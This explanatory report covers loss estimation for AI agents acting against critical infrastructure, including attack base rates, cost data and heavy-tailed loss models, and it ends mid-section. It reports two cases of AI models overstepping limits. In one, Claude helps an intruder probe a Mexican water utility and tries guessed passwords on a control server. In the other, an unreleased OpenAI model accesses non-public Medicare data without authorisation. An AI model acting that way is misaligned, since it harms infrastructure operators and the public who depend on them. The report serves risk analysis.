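# Estimating expected losses from AI systems that act autonomously against critical infrastructure

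## What is being estimated, and how expected loss is calculated

Expected loss is the average harm a hazard causes per year, taken over many years. For AI systems that act against critical infrastructure, the harm might be a blackout, a water outage or a closed hospital ward, and the estimate has two parts: how often such events happen and how much harm each one causes. Insurers have long split storm and fire losses in the same way. For AI systems, both parts are poorly known. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), written at the research group SaferAI, points to a shortage of data on harms that can be tied directly to AI. Estimates therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as records of attacks by people or expert judgement.

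### Infrastructure and the computers that run it

Critical infrastructure means services whose loss harms many people quickly, such as electricity, water, transport, health care and communications. US law defines it more loosely. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) traces this definition to a 2001 statute, which covers systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their loss would debilitate security, the economy or public health. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates protection across 16 sectors, and its list in *Critical Infrastructure Sectors* includes commercial facilities and financial services as well as dams and hospitals.

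The yearly number of "attacks on critical infrastructure" can vary considerably depending on which list of assets is used. According to the Congressional Research Service, a federal database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. A separate, stricter list held 1,404 assets in May 2021.

Most of these services depend on operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, as opposed to the office information technology (IT) that handles email and invoices. OT once ran on isolated networks with its own protocols. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, operators have since connected OT to business systems and moved it onto standard computers and operating systems. An intruder who gets into the office network can therefore more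 easily reach the physical equipment.

CISA's *Ransomware Impacting Pipeline Operations*, an alert first published in February 2020, describes an attack on a natural gas compression facility in the United States. The attacker used a phishing link to get into the office network, then crossed into the OT network because the operator had not properly separated the two. The attacker ran off-the-shelf ransomware on both networks, encrypting files and disabling Windows machines that collect and display live readings from the plant. The ransomware never reached the controllers that work the equipment directly, and the operator never lost control. But staff could no longer see all of what the plant was doing, and they decided on an orderly shutdown, which took four hours. Other compression stations on the line could not run without this one, so the whole pipeline was shut down for about two days.

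The attackers may not have intended any of this. *Assessment of Ransomware Event at U.S. Pipeline Operator*, by the industrial security company Dragos, found no indication that they had specifically targeted control systems. Much of the loss came from a management decision and the layout of the pipeline.

*What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a different kind of damage at a food producer in Israel, where an intruder switched refrigeration valves to manual and held them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The attack took some knowledge of refrigeration, which Help Net Security considers the scarce ingredient in attacks on machinery. An estimate has to cover both precautionary shutdowns and broken machines, and AI might well change the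 number of each by a different amount.

### Three routes from an AI agent to a loss

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using software tools such as a browser or a command line. Agents can harm infrastructure in three ways, whose boundaries need careful definition.

In a directed attack, a person chooses the target and an agent carries out most of the steps. In January 2026, an unknown intruder in the office network of a water utility serving Monterrey, Mexico, told Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to gather intelligence on that network. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Claude found a server that links the office systems to the plant's controls, judged it a valuable target, read the vendor's documentation, assembled a list of likely passwords and tried them on the login page. None worked, and Dragos saw no further evidence that the intruder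 had got into the OT network. The case is borderline because, as WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a notice to water companies, points out, nobody had explicitly told Claude to look for control systems. It still counts as a directed attack because a person had chosen the utility and wanted the break-in, and Claude's choice of server served that purpose.

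An unauthorised agent action is an action on someone else's system that nobody asked the agent to take, or that someone had told it not to take. On June 18, 2026, an unreleased model that OpenAI was evaluating accessed non-public statistics of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports the company's account that the model was searching for answers, that it reached no personal health records, and that the breach was accidental. If that account is right, nobody wanted the entry, unlike in Monterrey. No patient lost a service either. A count of unauthorised actions is therefore not a count of losses, and most of the difficulty lies in estimating losses from the actions.

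The remaining route is a mistake by an operator's own agent, using access that the operator gave it. For example, an agent that sets pump schedules for a water company might misread a demand forecast and drain a tank overnight. This involves no break-in, but if the same agent used its credentials to enter the pump manufacturer's network, that would be an unauthorised action. Mistakes inside the plant belong with ordinary operating errors, which NIST already counts among the threats to OT, and the operator can limit them by withdrawing the agent's access. What follows is mainly about directed attacks and unauthorised actions.

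### From events to a yearly figure

Let N be the number of loss events in a year, and let X₁, X₂ and so on be the cost of each. The total loss for the year is

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

Frequency is the expected number of loss events in a year, E[N]. Severity is the size of the loss once an event has happened, and E[X] is its mean. If the number of events has no bearing on their size, and all the events draw their costs from the same distribution, then the expected annual loss is

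E[S] = E[N] × E[X]

In a year with exactly n events, the average total loss is n × E[X]. Averaging over all possible values of n gives an expected annual loss of E[N] × E[X]. If there are four events a year on average, with a mean cost of $5 million each, the expected annual loss is $20 million.

The condition about number and size can easily fail. Suppose half of all years are quiet, with two events at $1 million each, and half are bad, with 20 events at $10 million each because one software flaw hit many sites. The true average is $101 million a year. An analyst who multiplies the average count, 11, by the midpoint of the two severities, $5.5 million, gets $60.5 million. Many losses at once from one cause are usually called accumulation, and many copies of one AI model could be such a cause.

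Frequency breaks down into smaller factors. For attacks, Murray and colleagues multiply the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds at every step, and the damage. As a hypothetical example, if twenty groups each make five attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks is one a year. At $30 million per attack, the expected annual loss is $30 million. If AI doubles the attempts and raises the chance of success to 1.5%, the expected number of successful attacks rises to three a year and the loss to $90 million. Uplift is the factor by which AI raises the number, success rate or damage of attacks compared with a world without it. In this example, it is two for attempts, 1.5 for success rate and three for expected loss.

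Unauthorised actions need a different chain, since no attacker starts them. The calculation could multiply the number of agent runs by the share that reach someone else's system, the share of those intrusions that stop a service, and the damage from each outage. If there were a million runs a year, one in 10,000 got into an outside system, and one in 1,000 of those intrusions caused an outage, there would be one outage every ten years on average. These numbers are invented too, and they are harder to replace with real estimates than those for directed attacks, where an analyst can start from the history of human attacks and multiply by an uplift. Murray and colleagues concede that loss-of-control scenarios, in which an AI system acts outside human control, have no such baseline.

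A base rate is the frequency of an event in a comparable past population, which an analyst uses as a starting estimate. A near miss is an event that went partway to a loss and then stopped, as the failed logins at Monterrey did. Exposure is the amount of activity that could produce an event, such as agent runs, agent hours or connected sites. Analysts need a figure for exposure to turn a count of incidents into a rate. In aviation, for example, US rules require that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours, and this limit is meaningful only because airlines log their hours.

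### The exceedance curve

An average doesn't show how losses vary from year to year. An exceedance curve gives the probability of losing more than any given amount in a year. The area under the curve equals the expected annual loss, so curves with very different shapes can have the same average.

A hazard that produces an average of ten events a year, each costing $10 million, has the same expected annual loss as a one-in-100-year event that costs $10 billion. Both come to $100 million (10 × $10 million and 1% × $10 billion). The table gives several points on each curve, assuming that the frequent events occur independently of one another, so that their yearly number follows a Poisson distribution, and that the rare event happens at most once a year.

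| Yearly loss of more than | Ten events a year at $10 million | One event in 100 years at $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 93% | 1% |
| $150 million | 5% | 1% |
| $200 million | 0.2% | 1% |
| $5 billion | effectively zero | 1% |

A company that faces the frequent losses can budget $100 million a year, pay for better defences, and see within a few years whether the losses become less frequent. Budgeting does little against the rare event, because a firm that sets aside $100 million a year and suffers the event in year three has only $300 million to cover a $10 billion loss. That firm has to ask whether it could survive the loss, whether anyone would insure it, and whether a change to the plant could stop one event from growing so large.

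The probability of a rare event is also harder to estimate from experience. The chance of seeing no event in ten years is about 90% if the yearly probability is 1% and about 60% if it is 5%, so a decade without one gives little evidence about which is correct. Where losses have a heavy tail, meaning that a few very large events make up most of the total, most of the expected loss lies in the part of the curve with the least data.

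A percentage next to a dollar figure can also describe either the chance of exceeding a given loss in a year or someone's confidence in an estimate of the average annual loss. Murray and colleagues want their method to support claims such as an X% probability of more than $Y in annual cyber damages, which is one point on an exceedance curve. They also give the example of being 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion, which is a claim about the average. Somebody could be certain that the rare event above has an expected annual loss of $100 million and still see a 99% chance of no loss next year. Murray and colleagues ask experts for ranges of the second kind, which express uncertainty about a parameter and leave out natural variation from year to year. Anyone who reads such a range as an exceedance curve will misjudge the risk of a year with large losses.

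### Who needs the estimates, and what money leaves out

Operators need these estimates to decide how much to spend on separating networks, keeping spare equipment and rehearsing manual operation. The gas company's emergency plan did not cover cyberattacks, and the company told CISA that it lacked knowledge of cybersecurity and faced too wide a range of possible scenarios. Insurers need the average loss to set a premium and the far end of the curve to decide how much capital to hold. Regulators and AI developers can use the estimates to set thresholds, the levels of risk at which a model should not be released without further safeguards. Murray and colleagues objected in 2025 that developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, but not for the harm likely to follow.

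These users do not all count the same losses. If a pipeline stops for two days, its owner counts the lost revenue, while a regulator would want to include losses to the factories and households it supplies. This difference alone can make two honest estimates of the same event differ by a factor of several.

Some harms have no obvious price. Murray and colleagues count only economic damage, in US dollars, when they apply their method to cyberattacks. NIST lists danger to human life, serious environmental damage and financial loss among the risks of operational technology (OT). After 2009, the US programme for ranking critical assets judged them by deaths, economic loss, the length of a mass evacuation and the effect on national security. If a contaminated water supply killed 30 people and cost $5 million to clean up, it would appear as a small loss on a curve that measures only dollars. An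 analyst can assign a dollar value to each death and add it to the economic loss, or draw a second exceedance curve for deaths.

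## How often cyberattacks have disrupted infrastructure

An estimate of how often AI agents will stop a service can start from how often human attackers have done so. The best public count is in *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026), which counted 57 cyberattacks with physical consequences worldwide in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. Waterfall Security Solutions, where Ginter works, publishes the report with ICS STRIVE, a repository of industrial incidents.

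### What the 57 attacks were

To qualify, an attack must be deliberate and must have a physical effect, such as a production stoppage, damaged equipment or an injury. Data theft and the cost of cleaning up computers are not enough. The attack must also appear in public sources and hit manufacturing, building automation, heavy industry, transport or similar infrastructure, and the research team must agree with high confidence that it meets all these criteria. Outages caused by employees' mistakes or faulty software don't count, and it is unclear whether an unauthorised action by an AI agent would count.

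Ginter and colleagues leave out hospitals, telephone networks and retail chains because industrial operators do not see them as similar targets. This is a serious gap for critical infrastructure. Ransomware hit 477 health care organisations in 2025, according to figures from the security company Cyble in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Threat Actors Ramp Up Attacks on Industrial Environments*. The figure does not show how many of them had to turn patients away.

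The list is also too broad for this purpose. It includes a Canadian chocolate maker, a German napkin factory and a French manufacturer of windows and doors. Only seven of the 57 cases fall under oil and gas, water, electricity, or metals and mining, and another 14 under transport. Electricity and water account for three of the seven: a small hydroelectric plant in Poland, a dam in Norway, and a Canadian water utility where someone tampered with the pressure. Ginter and colleagues attribute all three to hacktivists, who attack for a political cause and are usually unpaid amateurs. At the Norwegian dam, the intruders got past a weak password and released an extra 497 litres of water a second for four hours into a river that can carry 20,000 litres a second.

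Each of the 57 cases counts equally, whatever its size. They range from pedestrian crossings in Silicon Valley that played prank recordings to the attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which closed its factories for up to five weeks and was by far the costliest of the year. An estimate of the base rate for long power or water outages should therefore start from a much lower number.

Ginter and colleagues conclude that ransomware gangs were behind a clear majority of the attacks, but this assumes that some attacks with an unknown attacker were also ransomware. Their list has 24 ransomware cases, 19 with an unknown attacker, 11 by hacktivists and three by states, so confirmed ransomware makes up 42%. It becomes a majority if at least five of the unknown cases were ransomware too. Ginter and colleagues think most of them were, since hacktivists usually boast about their attacks, state attacks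 are rare, and the public record seldom contradicts the ransomware explanation. This seems reasonable, though nobody can check it case by case.

The 14 attacks by states and hacktivists were twice as many as the year before, and five had a clear link to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The 14 ranged from a US military attack that stopped Iran from launching surface-to-air missiles at American aircraft to false GPS signals that ran a container ship aground in the Red Sea.

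Waterfall sells the kind of hardware that the report recommends for protecting OT networks, so it has a commercial reason to make the threat look large. Yet the report leads with a fall of 25% and lists every case with references so that others can check it. Dale Peterson, an independent commentator on industrial security, praises both choices. He thinks the number of publicly known attacks with physical effects remained very small in 2025 and has hardly changed since 2022. He is less happy with the claim that state and hacktivist attacks "doubled", because he considers percentages useless on numbers this small. State attacks fell from six to three, while hacktivist attacks rose from one to 11. He also notes that the 146% rise in affected sites announced in the previous edition came largely from three incidents, which hit 600, 200 and 156 sites.

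### How much of the change is chance

If attacks occur independently and at a steady average rate, the number per year follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. For a mean of 57 attacks, the standard deviation is about 7.5. If 57 attacks occur in one year, the 95% confidence interval for the true average is about 43 to 74 a year.

The difference between two such annual counts has a standard deviation equal to the square root of their sum. For 2024 and 2025 this is √(76 + 57), or about 11.5, so the fall of 19 attacks is about 1.6 standard deviations. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. The same calculation works for subsets of the attacks.

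| Attacks | 2024 | 2025 | Change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76 | 57 | −1.6 |
| States and hacktivists | 7 | 14 | +1.5 |
| Ransomware and unknown attackers | 69 | 43 | −2.5 |

The evidence that state and hacktivist attacks doubled is no stronger than the evidence that the total fell. The drop in the remaining cases is less likely to be due to chance, which would produce a drop at least this large only 1% to 2% of the time. But an analyst who looks at several subgroups will usually find one that changed a lot, and the attacks are not fully independent. A single ransomware gang may use the same software flaw against many companies, and one war can set off a series of attacks. If this clustering doubled the variance, the drop would be about 1.7 standard deviations instead of 2.5.

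Ginter and colleagues offer some explanations for a real decline in ransomware. Some gangs now steal data and threaten to publish it without encrypting anything, a major supplier of ransomware services closed in mid-2025, and arrests and sanctions may have deterred some recruits. In *Consequential OT Breaches Dropped in 2025*, Ginter concedes that no definitive answer is possible. None of these effects looks permanent to him, and the report forecasts that ransomware will start growing again in 2026 and 2027, at close to its historic rate of 30% to 60% a year. *Industrial Ransomware Analysis for Q3 2026* (Mooney, 2026) reports an 11% increase in industrial ransomware for the quarter, which fits the direction of that forecast but doesn't measure how many plants stopped.

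Assuming a steady rate also works poorly over longer periods. Attacks with physical consequences rose sharply between about 2019 and 2021, as ransomware spread, so an average from earlier years would have been far too low for later ones. Ginter and colleagues warn that automated AI attacks could cause another such jump. When they wrote in early 2026, they knew of no public report of a truly independent AI attack aimed at industrial control systems.

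### What the count misses

Ginter and colleagues are certain that their figure is too low. Many operators must report attacks to regulators, who keep the reports confidential. Lawyers tend to advise companies to publish only what the law requires, which in most countries is information that might influence investors. In war zones and under authoritarian governments, officials can order victims to deny that anything happened. First accounts may be wrong in other places too. When check-in and baggage systems failed at Kuala Lumpur airport in March 2025, the authorities at first denied that flights were affected, but passengers contradicted them.

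Ginter and colleagues nevertheless reject the idea that many serious outages went unreported. Their better argument is that people notice when the power goes out or a factory sends its workers home. They also cite a 2025 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which 22% of 330 respondents had suffered a security incident and 15% of those incidents had degraded or stopped an engineering system. They consider the resulting total of about ten cases small.

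But ten out of 330 is 3% in a single year. At that rate, 10,000 industrial companies would have about 300 outages, five times the published count. That isn't a good estimate either, because the survey included mistakes by insiders and industries outside the count, and people who have had an incident may be more likely to respond. Still, the survey doesn't support the idea that the published count is nearly complete.

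The gap is wider in the next edition of the survey. According to Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, 34% of nearly 700 respondents reported an incident in the past year, and 72% said that incidents led to downtime of a facility or system. If the 72% applies to organisations that had an incident, about 170 organisations in the sample had downtime, three times the worldwide count for 2025. Part of the difference must come from the wording, since "downtime" of one system can be far less serious than a stopped plant.

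Most of the missing cases are probably small. An analyst could keep the published number of shutdowns that last weeks and increase the number of short ones several-fold, but the public data aren't enough to determine the multiplier.

Many of the recorded attacks never reached the machinery, because Ginter and colleagues also count attacks on office computers that stopped production. Before 2025, roughly 30% of cases involved a direct compromise of operational technology, 30% were precautionary shutdowns, 30% came from the loss of an IT system that production needed, and 10% began with a stoppage at a supplier or customer. Jaguar Land Rover's factories could no longer order parts automatically once the company's business software was down. For 2025, 65% of the public accounts had too little detail to show how the attack had stopped operations, so Ginter and colleagues no longer track the cause.

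TechTarget's *News brief* reports that the security company TXOne traced 96% of operational technology (OT) incidents in 2025 to a break-in to IT systems, so an AI agent that can break into an office network may be able to stop a plant without knowing anything about how it works.

### Why Dragos counts thousands

Dragos's annual report on 2025 gives a far larger figure of 3,300 industrial organisations hit by ransomware, more than two-thirds of them in manufacturing. Dragos also sells OT security, but most of the gap comes from what each publisher counts. Dragos's total can include an organisation whose office files were encrypted even if no machine stopped, while Ginter and colleagues count only incidents with a public account of a physical effect.

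If the Dragos total included all 43 of the ransomware and unknown cases, about 1.3% of the victims in that total would have had a publicly confirmed stoppage. The true share must be higher, because companies keep many stoppages quiet. Dragos adds that victims often label an incident "IT only" when it also affected operational technology (OT), because engineering workstations and operator screens run Windows and look like office machines.

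The two publishers also disagree about the trend. Dragos reports a 64% rise in ransomware attacks on industrial organisations in 2025, the year in which Ginter and colleagues recorded a fall. Both can be right if gangs are turning from encrypting files to stealing them, because the number of victims can then grow while fewer factories stop. Ginter and colleagues cite Microsoft figures that suggest such a shift. Ransomware attacks that reached encryption grew by only 7% in the year to June 2025, after growing by 102% the year before.

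Counts that use nearly the same unit can also differ widely. Cyble recorded 600 ransomware victims in manufacturing in 2025, whereas manufacturing's two-thirds share of the Dragos total would be 2,200. The two companies may define manufacturing differently or monitor different sources. Using the Dragos figure instead of Cyble's would make a model's estimated loss almost four times as large, even before accounting for AI.

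### Attacks on the grid in Ukraine and Poland

None of the 57 cases cut off electricity to a town. The best-known attacks that did were in Ukraine. In December 2015, attackers shut down part of the grid, affecting about 250,000 people, according to ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*, and a similar attack followed in 2016. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026) links both outages to a group that Dragos calls Electrum, which relies on another group, Kamacite, to break into the networks first. With so few events, one more or one fewer would change the estimated rate substantially.

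Cyberattacks nearly disrupted Poland's energy supply on 29 December 2025, during a period of frost and snowstorms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. The intruders entered the farms' systems through remote-access devices that lacked two-factor authentication, and many of the controllers behind those devices still had their factory passwords. They loaded corrupted software onto some controllers, which then restarted endlessly, and deleted the files on others. The grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the turbines and panels kept generating electricity.

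Ginter and colleagues class the whole attack as a near miss and leave it out of the 57 because power and heat continued to flow. The intruders had enough access to interrupt generation at the farms, but CERT Polska calculated that the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 had stopped generating at once. At the large heating plant, security software blocked a wiper, a program that destroys files. If the wiper had run, staff would have lost data and computers, but it is uncertain whether homes would have lost heat.

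In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed an attack on a second, smaller heating plant, which supplies about 50,000 residents. The attackers stopped a steam turbine there and the system that treats the plant's process water. They had reached the plant from a wind farm's substation through a private mobile network that the local grid operator used to connect to remote equipment. A common configuration error let one device on that network contact another. The Hacker News (2026) reports that staff began restoring the plant at about 7:30 a.m., while the attackers were still in the network. Customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

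This attack arguably belongs in the 2025 count. Ginter and colleagues included the small Polish hydroelectric plant because its turbine stopped, and this attack also stopped a turbine. Adding it would barely change the total of 57, but would raise the electricity count from one to two.

The attack on the Polish energy plant also nearly went unnoticed. A contractor was doing maintenance there that day, and staff assumed its engineers had made a mistake, according to Help Net Security's *Previously unseen entry vector used to breach Polish energy plant* (2026). They reported the outage for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks, and it needed more than three months to establish what had happened. Without those other attacks, the outage might well have been recorded as human error.

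Investigators disagree about who carried out the attack in Poland. CERT Polska blames a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attribute it with moderate confidence to a different group, which Dragos identifies as Electrum, The Hacker News reports. If Dragos is right, the same group carried out the attacks in Ukraine and Poland, and the frequency of grid attacks depends heavily on that group's decisions. CERT Polska's attribution would mean that at least two groups are willing to attack a country's power supply, so a model that multiplies the number of actors by the attempts each makes should start with a higher number of actors.

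### Why most intrusions never become outages

Far more groups break into industrial networks than disrupt operations. Dragos tracks 26 groups that threaten operational technology, of which 11 were active in 2025. One of them, Voltzite, reached the engineering workstations of US pipeline operations and copied configuration files and alarm data to learn what would shut down the process. Kamacite scanned industrial devices in the United States from March to July 2025. Dragos mentions no outage from either campaign.

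Attackers' motives partly explain this record. Criminals want to be paid, and stopping a plant helps them only by putting pressure on the victim. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, argues in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* that gangs avoid hurting people because it is bad for business. Governments have reason to fear similar attacks in return. Hacktivists want visible damage, but they mostly find small, poorly protected sites.

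Many attackers who want to break machinery also fail because they lack the skill, as in the refrigeration attack in Israel. Help Net Security describes ZionSiphon, malware written for Israeli water treatment and desalination plants and apparently intended to raise chlorine levels and water pressure. An error in the code that checks for the right target makes the program delete itself. Even without that error, the function meant to change chlorine levels only adds a block of text to a settings file.

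Physical systems can also keep running for a time without their computers, as the Polish wind farms did, and staff can sometimes run them by hand. But Muncaster reports that only 15% of respondents to the 2026 SANS survey said they were fully able to sustain critical operations manually for more than 48 hours, and 40% didn't know whether they could.

These limits may weaken. Katell Thielemann, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, worries in the same TechTarget article that AI can absorb technical drawings and process manuals from public sources, so hacktivists could learn what only well-funded state teams used to know. She gives no figures for how often this happens. State groups are a separate problem, because the access they already have would let them attack many sites at once in a war. Many years with few outages are weak evidence against that, since the groups may not have been ordered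 to use that access.

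## What cyberattacks and outages have cost

An analyst needs a cost for each stoppage to turn a count of stopped plants into an expected loss. Many of the cost figures that people quote come from five events. These figures measure such different things that it makes little sense to average or even rank them.

### Five events that serve as yardsticks

Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program that wipes computers, in June 2017 through an update to Ukrainian tax software. It spread by itself to companies with no part in the conflict. The usual figure for the worldwide damage, $10 billion, is a White House estimate that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to Wired in 2018. The drug maker Merck put its loss at $870 million, the delivery company FedEx at $400 million and the shipping line Maersk at up to $300 million. Those three losses total about $1.6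 billion, and the White House did not publish a breakdown of the rest.

The best-known figure from the Colonial Pipeline attack is the ransom, which is a poor guide to what a pipeline shutdown costs. The company carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast, and it shut its pipeline for about five days in May 2021 after ransomware reached its office computers. *Who Pays*, Surnow's analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts the ransom at $4.4 million, about half of which the Justice Department later recovered. Surnow points out that the total cost also includes disruption, legal fees and recovery. Drivers who found filling stations empty had losses too.

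Change Healthcare processes payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. A ransomware attack in February 2024 took its systems down for weeks, and its owner, UnitedHealth Group, reported a cost of about $3.1 billion for the year. Roughly $2.2 billion of that was spent responding to the attack, and the rest was lost business. These figures cover only UnitedHealth, so they exclude the losses of clinics that went unpaid. When the American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals, 94% reported financial harm and 74% reported a direct effect on patient care.

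On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a defective file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's count. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix, which models cloud outages for insurers, estimated $5.4 billion in direct losses for the Fortune 500 (the largest US companies), excluding Microsoft. It expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of this. The figure omits smaller firms and nearly everyone outside the United States. The outage is a useful comparison for unauthorised actions by AI agents because nobody intended the harm and it spread through privileged access to many machines at once.

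The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent British body that grades large cyber events, estimated that the cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the UK economy £1.9 billion, or about $2.5 billion according to Hallam (2025) in *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*. The estimate includes interrupted business, incident response, rebuilt computer systems and supply chain losses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. BusinessCloud reports that most of the loss came from reduced manufacturing output.

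The attackers targeted only Jaguar Land Rover, but the shutdown affected more than 5,000 organisations, according to NFDA's notice to car dealers, *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025). The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* reports that the company bears over half of the £1.9 billion national cost. The company's accounts for the quarter to September 2025 show £196 million in exceptional cyber costs, about a tenth of the national total.

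The Centre published its estimate in October 2025, before production had fully recovered, and gave a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. Wells (2025), in Reinsurance News, notes that the loss could be higher if the attack had seriously affected operational technology. Over the five weeks of the shutdown, £1.9 billion is about £54 million a day. A daily rate is easier to apply to other stoppages than a total, although the first days may cost less while suppliers and dealers still have stock.

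### What the loss databases show

These events became benchmarks because they were unusually large. Even among extreme incidents involving several organisations, the median cost is $90 million, according to Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study, Tsunami Edition*. For ordinary incidents, researchers use databases of losses that companies have disclosed.

*Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) reviews a study by Sasha Romanosky (2016) of a sample of 12,000 cyber incidents. The data came from Advisen, a company that collects public records for insurers, and fewer than 1,000 of the incidents had a known cost. Romanosky ran regressions on the logarithm of the cost, a common choice for amounts that vary by factors of ten or more. Larger companies lost more, but losses grew much more slowly than revenue.

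Martin Eling, an insurance economist, and his co-authors used a database of operational losses of at least $100,000. Biener, Eling and Wirfs (2015) found 994 cyber losses in it, and Eling and Wirfs (2019) used 1,579. The later study separates "cyber risks of daily life" from extreme ones. It models losses above a high threshold with a generalised Pareto distribution, which can fall off much more slowly than a bell curve. Fitting these losses separately keeps the many small losses from determining the shape of the curve for the large ones.

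Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which CISA sponsored, is the most recent of these studies. It uses the successor to Advisen's database, which now has more than 150,000 incidents, and reports losses from 2015 to 2024 in 2024 dollars.

| Study | Median loss | Mean loss | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanosky, data breaches only | $170,000 | $5.9 million | 35 |
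| Biener, Eling and Wirfs | $1.9 million | $40.5 million | 22 |
| Cyentia Institute | $603,000 | $14 million | 23 |

The $100,000 floor helps to explain why the losses in the second row are larger. In all three studies the mean is more than 20 times the median, so confusing the two can badly distort an estimate. Cyentia Institute puts a typical utility's chance of at least one incident in a year at 4.5%. Multiplying this by the median loss for all industries gives $27,000 a year, while multiplying it by the mean gives $630,000. The formula for expected annual loss requires the mean, because the median only indicates what a company should expect to pay for a typical incident.

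Company size makes the most difference in the largest losses. In the Cyentia Institute data, the median loss for firms with more than $10 billion in revenue is about six times that for firms with less than $100 million. At the 95th percentile, the loss that only one incident in 20 exceeds, the larger firms lose 29 times as much ($266 million compared with $9.1 million). Loss estimates scaled from the number of stolen records are unreliable. A separate Cyentia analysis found about a 37% chance that such an estimate is wrong by a factor of ten or more.

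The median loss also rose, from $190,000 in 2008 to $2.9 million in 2024, well above the pooled median for the decade, and the 90th percentile rose from $6 million to $28.5 million. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites an International Monetary Fund finding that extreme cyber losses had quadrupled since 2017. But the trend depends on the type of incident. The 90th percentile rose from $5 million to $27.6 million for ransomware but fell from $221 million to $7.4 million for other intrusions into computer systems. For estimating losses from attacks that stop a service, the ransomware figures are a better starting point than the overall average.

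Small incidents often go unreported, which makes the average loss in public records too high. But the Cyentia Institute's data mostly cover the victim's direct costs, such as response costs and lost revenue, and often omit indirect costs, which makes recorded losses too low. For infrastructure, where customers bear much of the loss, the omitted costs could be larger than the recorded ones.

### Why averages from short records mislead

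The simplest model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest possible loss is $10 million, the probability that a loss exceeds x is

P(X > x) = ($10 million / x)^α

The exponent α is the tail index, and a lower index means a heavier tail. Losses ten times as large are ten times as rare at an index of 1 and about 32 times as rare at 1.5. The median is $10 million × 2^(1/α), and the mean is $10 million × α/(α − 1) if α is above 1.

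| Tail index | Median loss | Mean loss | Chance that a loss exceeds $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $15.9 million | $30 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1.1 | $18.8 million | $110 million | 1 in 158 |
| 1 | $20 million | infinite | 1 in 100 |

A typical event costs about the same in every row, but the mean more than triples from the first row to the second and is infinite after that. When the mean is infinite, each loss is still finite, but the average of recorded losses never settles, because eventually a loss occurs that is large enough to raise it again. Real losses do have a ceiling, if only because wealth is limited. At an index of 1, the mean is $79 million if no event can cost more than $10 billion and $125 million if the ceiling is $1 trillion, so the mean depends on a guess about disasters that nobody has seen.

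Suppose the true index is 1.1, the true mean loss is $110 million, and an analyst has a record of 20 losses. There is an even chance that none of them exceeds $216 million. Records without a loss that large average only about $30 million, because nearly three-quarters of the true mean comes from losses above $216 million. An analyst with such a record would underestimate the mean by a factor of almost four and would see no sign of the error in the data. If the next event cost $10 billion, the average of the 21 losses would jump to about $500 million, which is far too high.

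The same record is too short to estimate the tail index precisely. With 20 losses and an estimate of 1.2, the standard error is about 1.2/√20, or 0.27. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.7, so the data are compatible with either an infinite mean or a fairly mild tail.

Even with a large database, estimates of the largest losses can differ depending on the curve used. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, has a mean of about $11 million when matched to the Cyentia Institute's median and 95th percentile ($32 million). Replacing the part above the 95th percentile with a Pareto tail with an index of 1.2 raises the mean to about $12 million. Both means are fairly close to the $14 million in the data. Both curves look acceptable, and their estimates differ substantially only for very rare losses.

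| Share of incidents above the amount | Log-normal | Pareto tail, index 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1.0 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $4.8 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $18 billion | $39 billion |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $58 billion | $264 billion |

Public sources now record about 12,000 incidents a year. If all of them followed these curves, a one-in-a-million loss would occur about once in 80 years, and the two models' estimates of its size would differ by more than a factor of four. The true interval is probably longer, because costly incidents are more likely to have a published cost. Databases of this kind cannot be used to determine which curve is right, so insurers use hypothetical catastrophes to estimate losses this large.

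### The yearly total for all cybercrime

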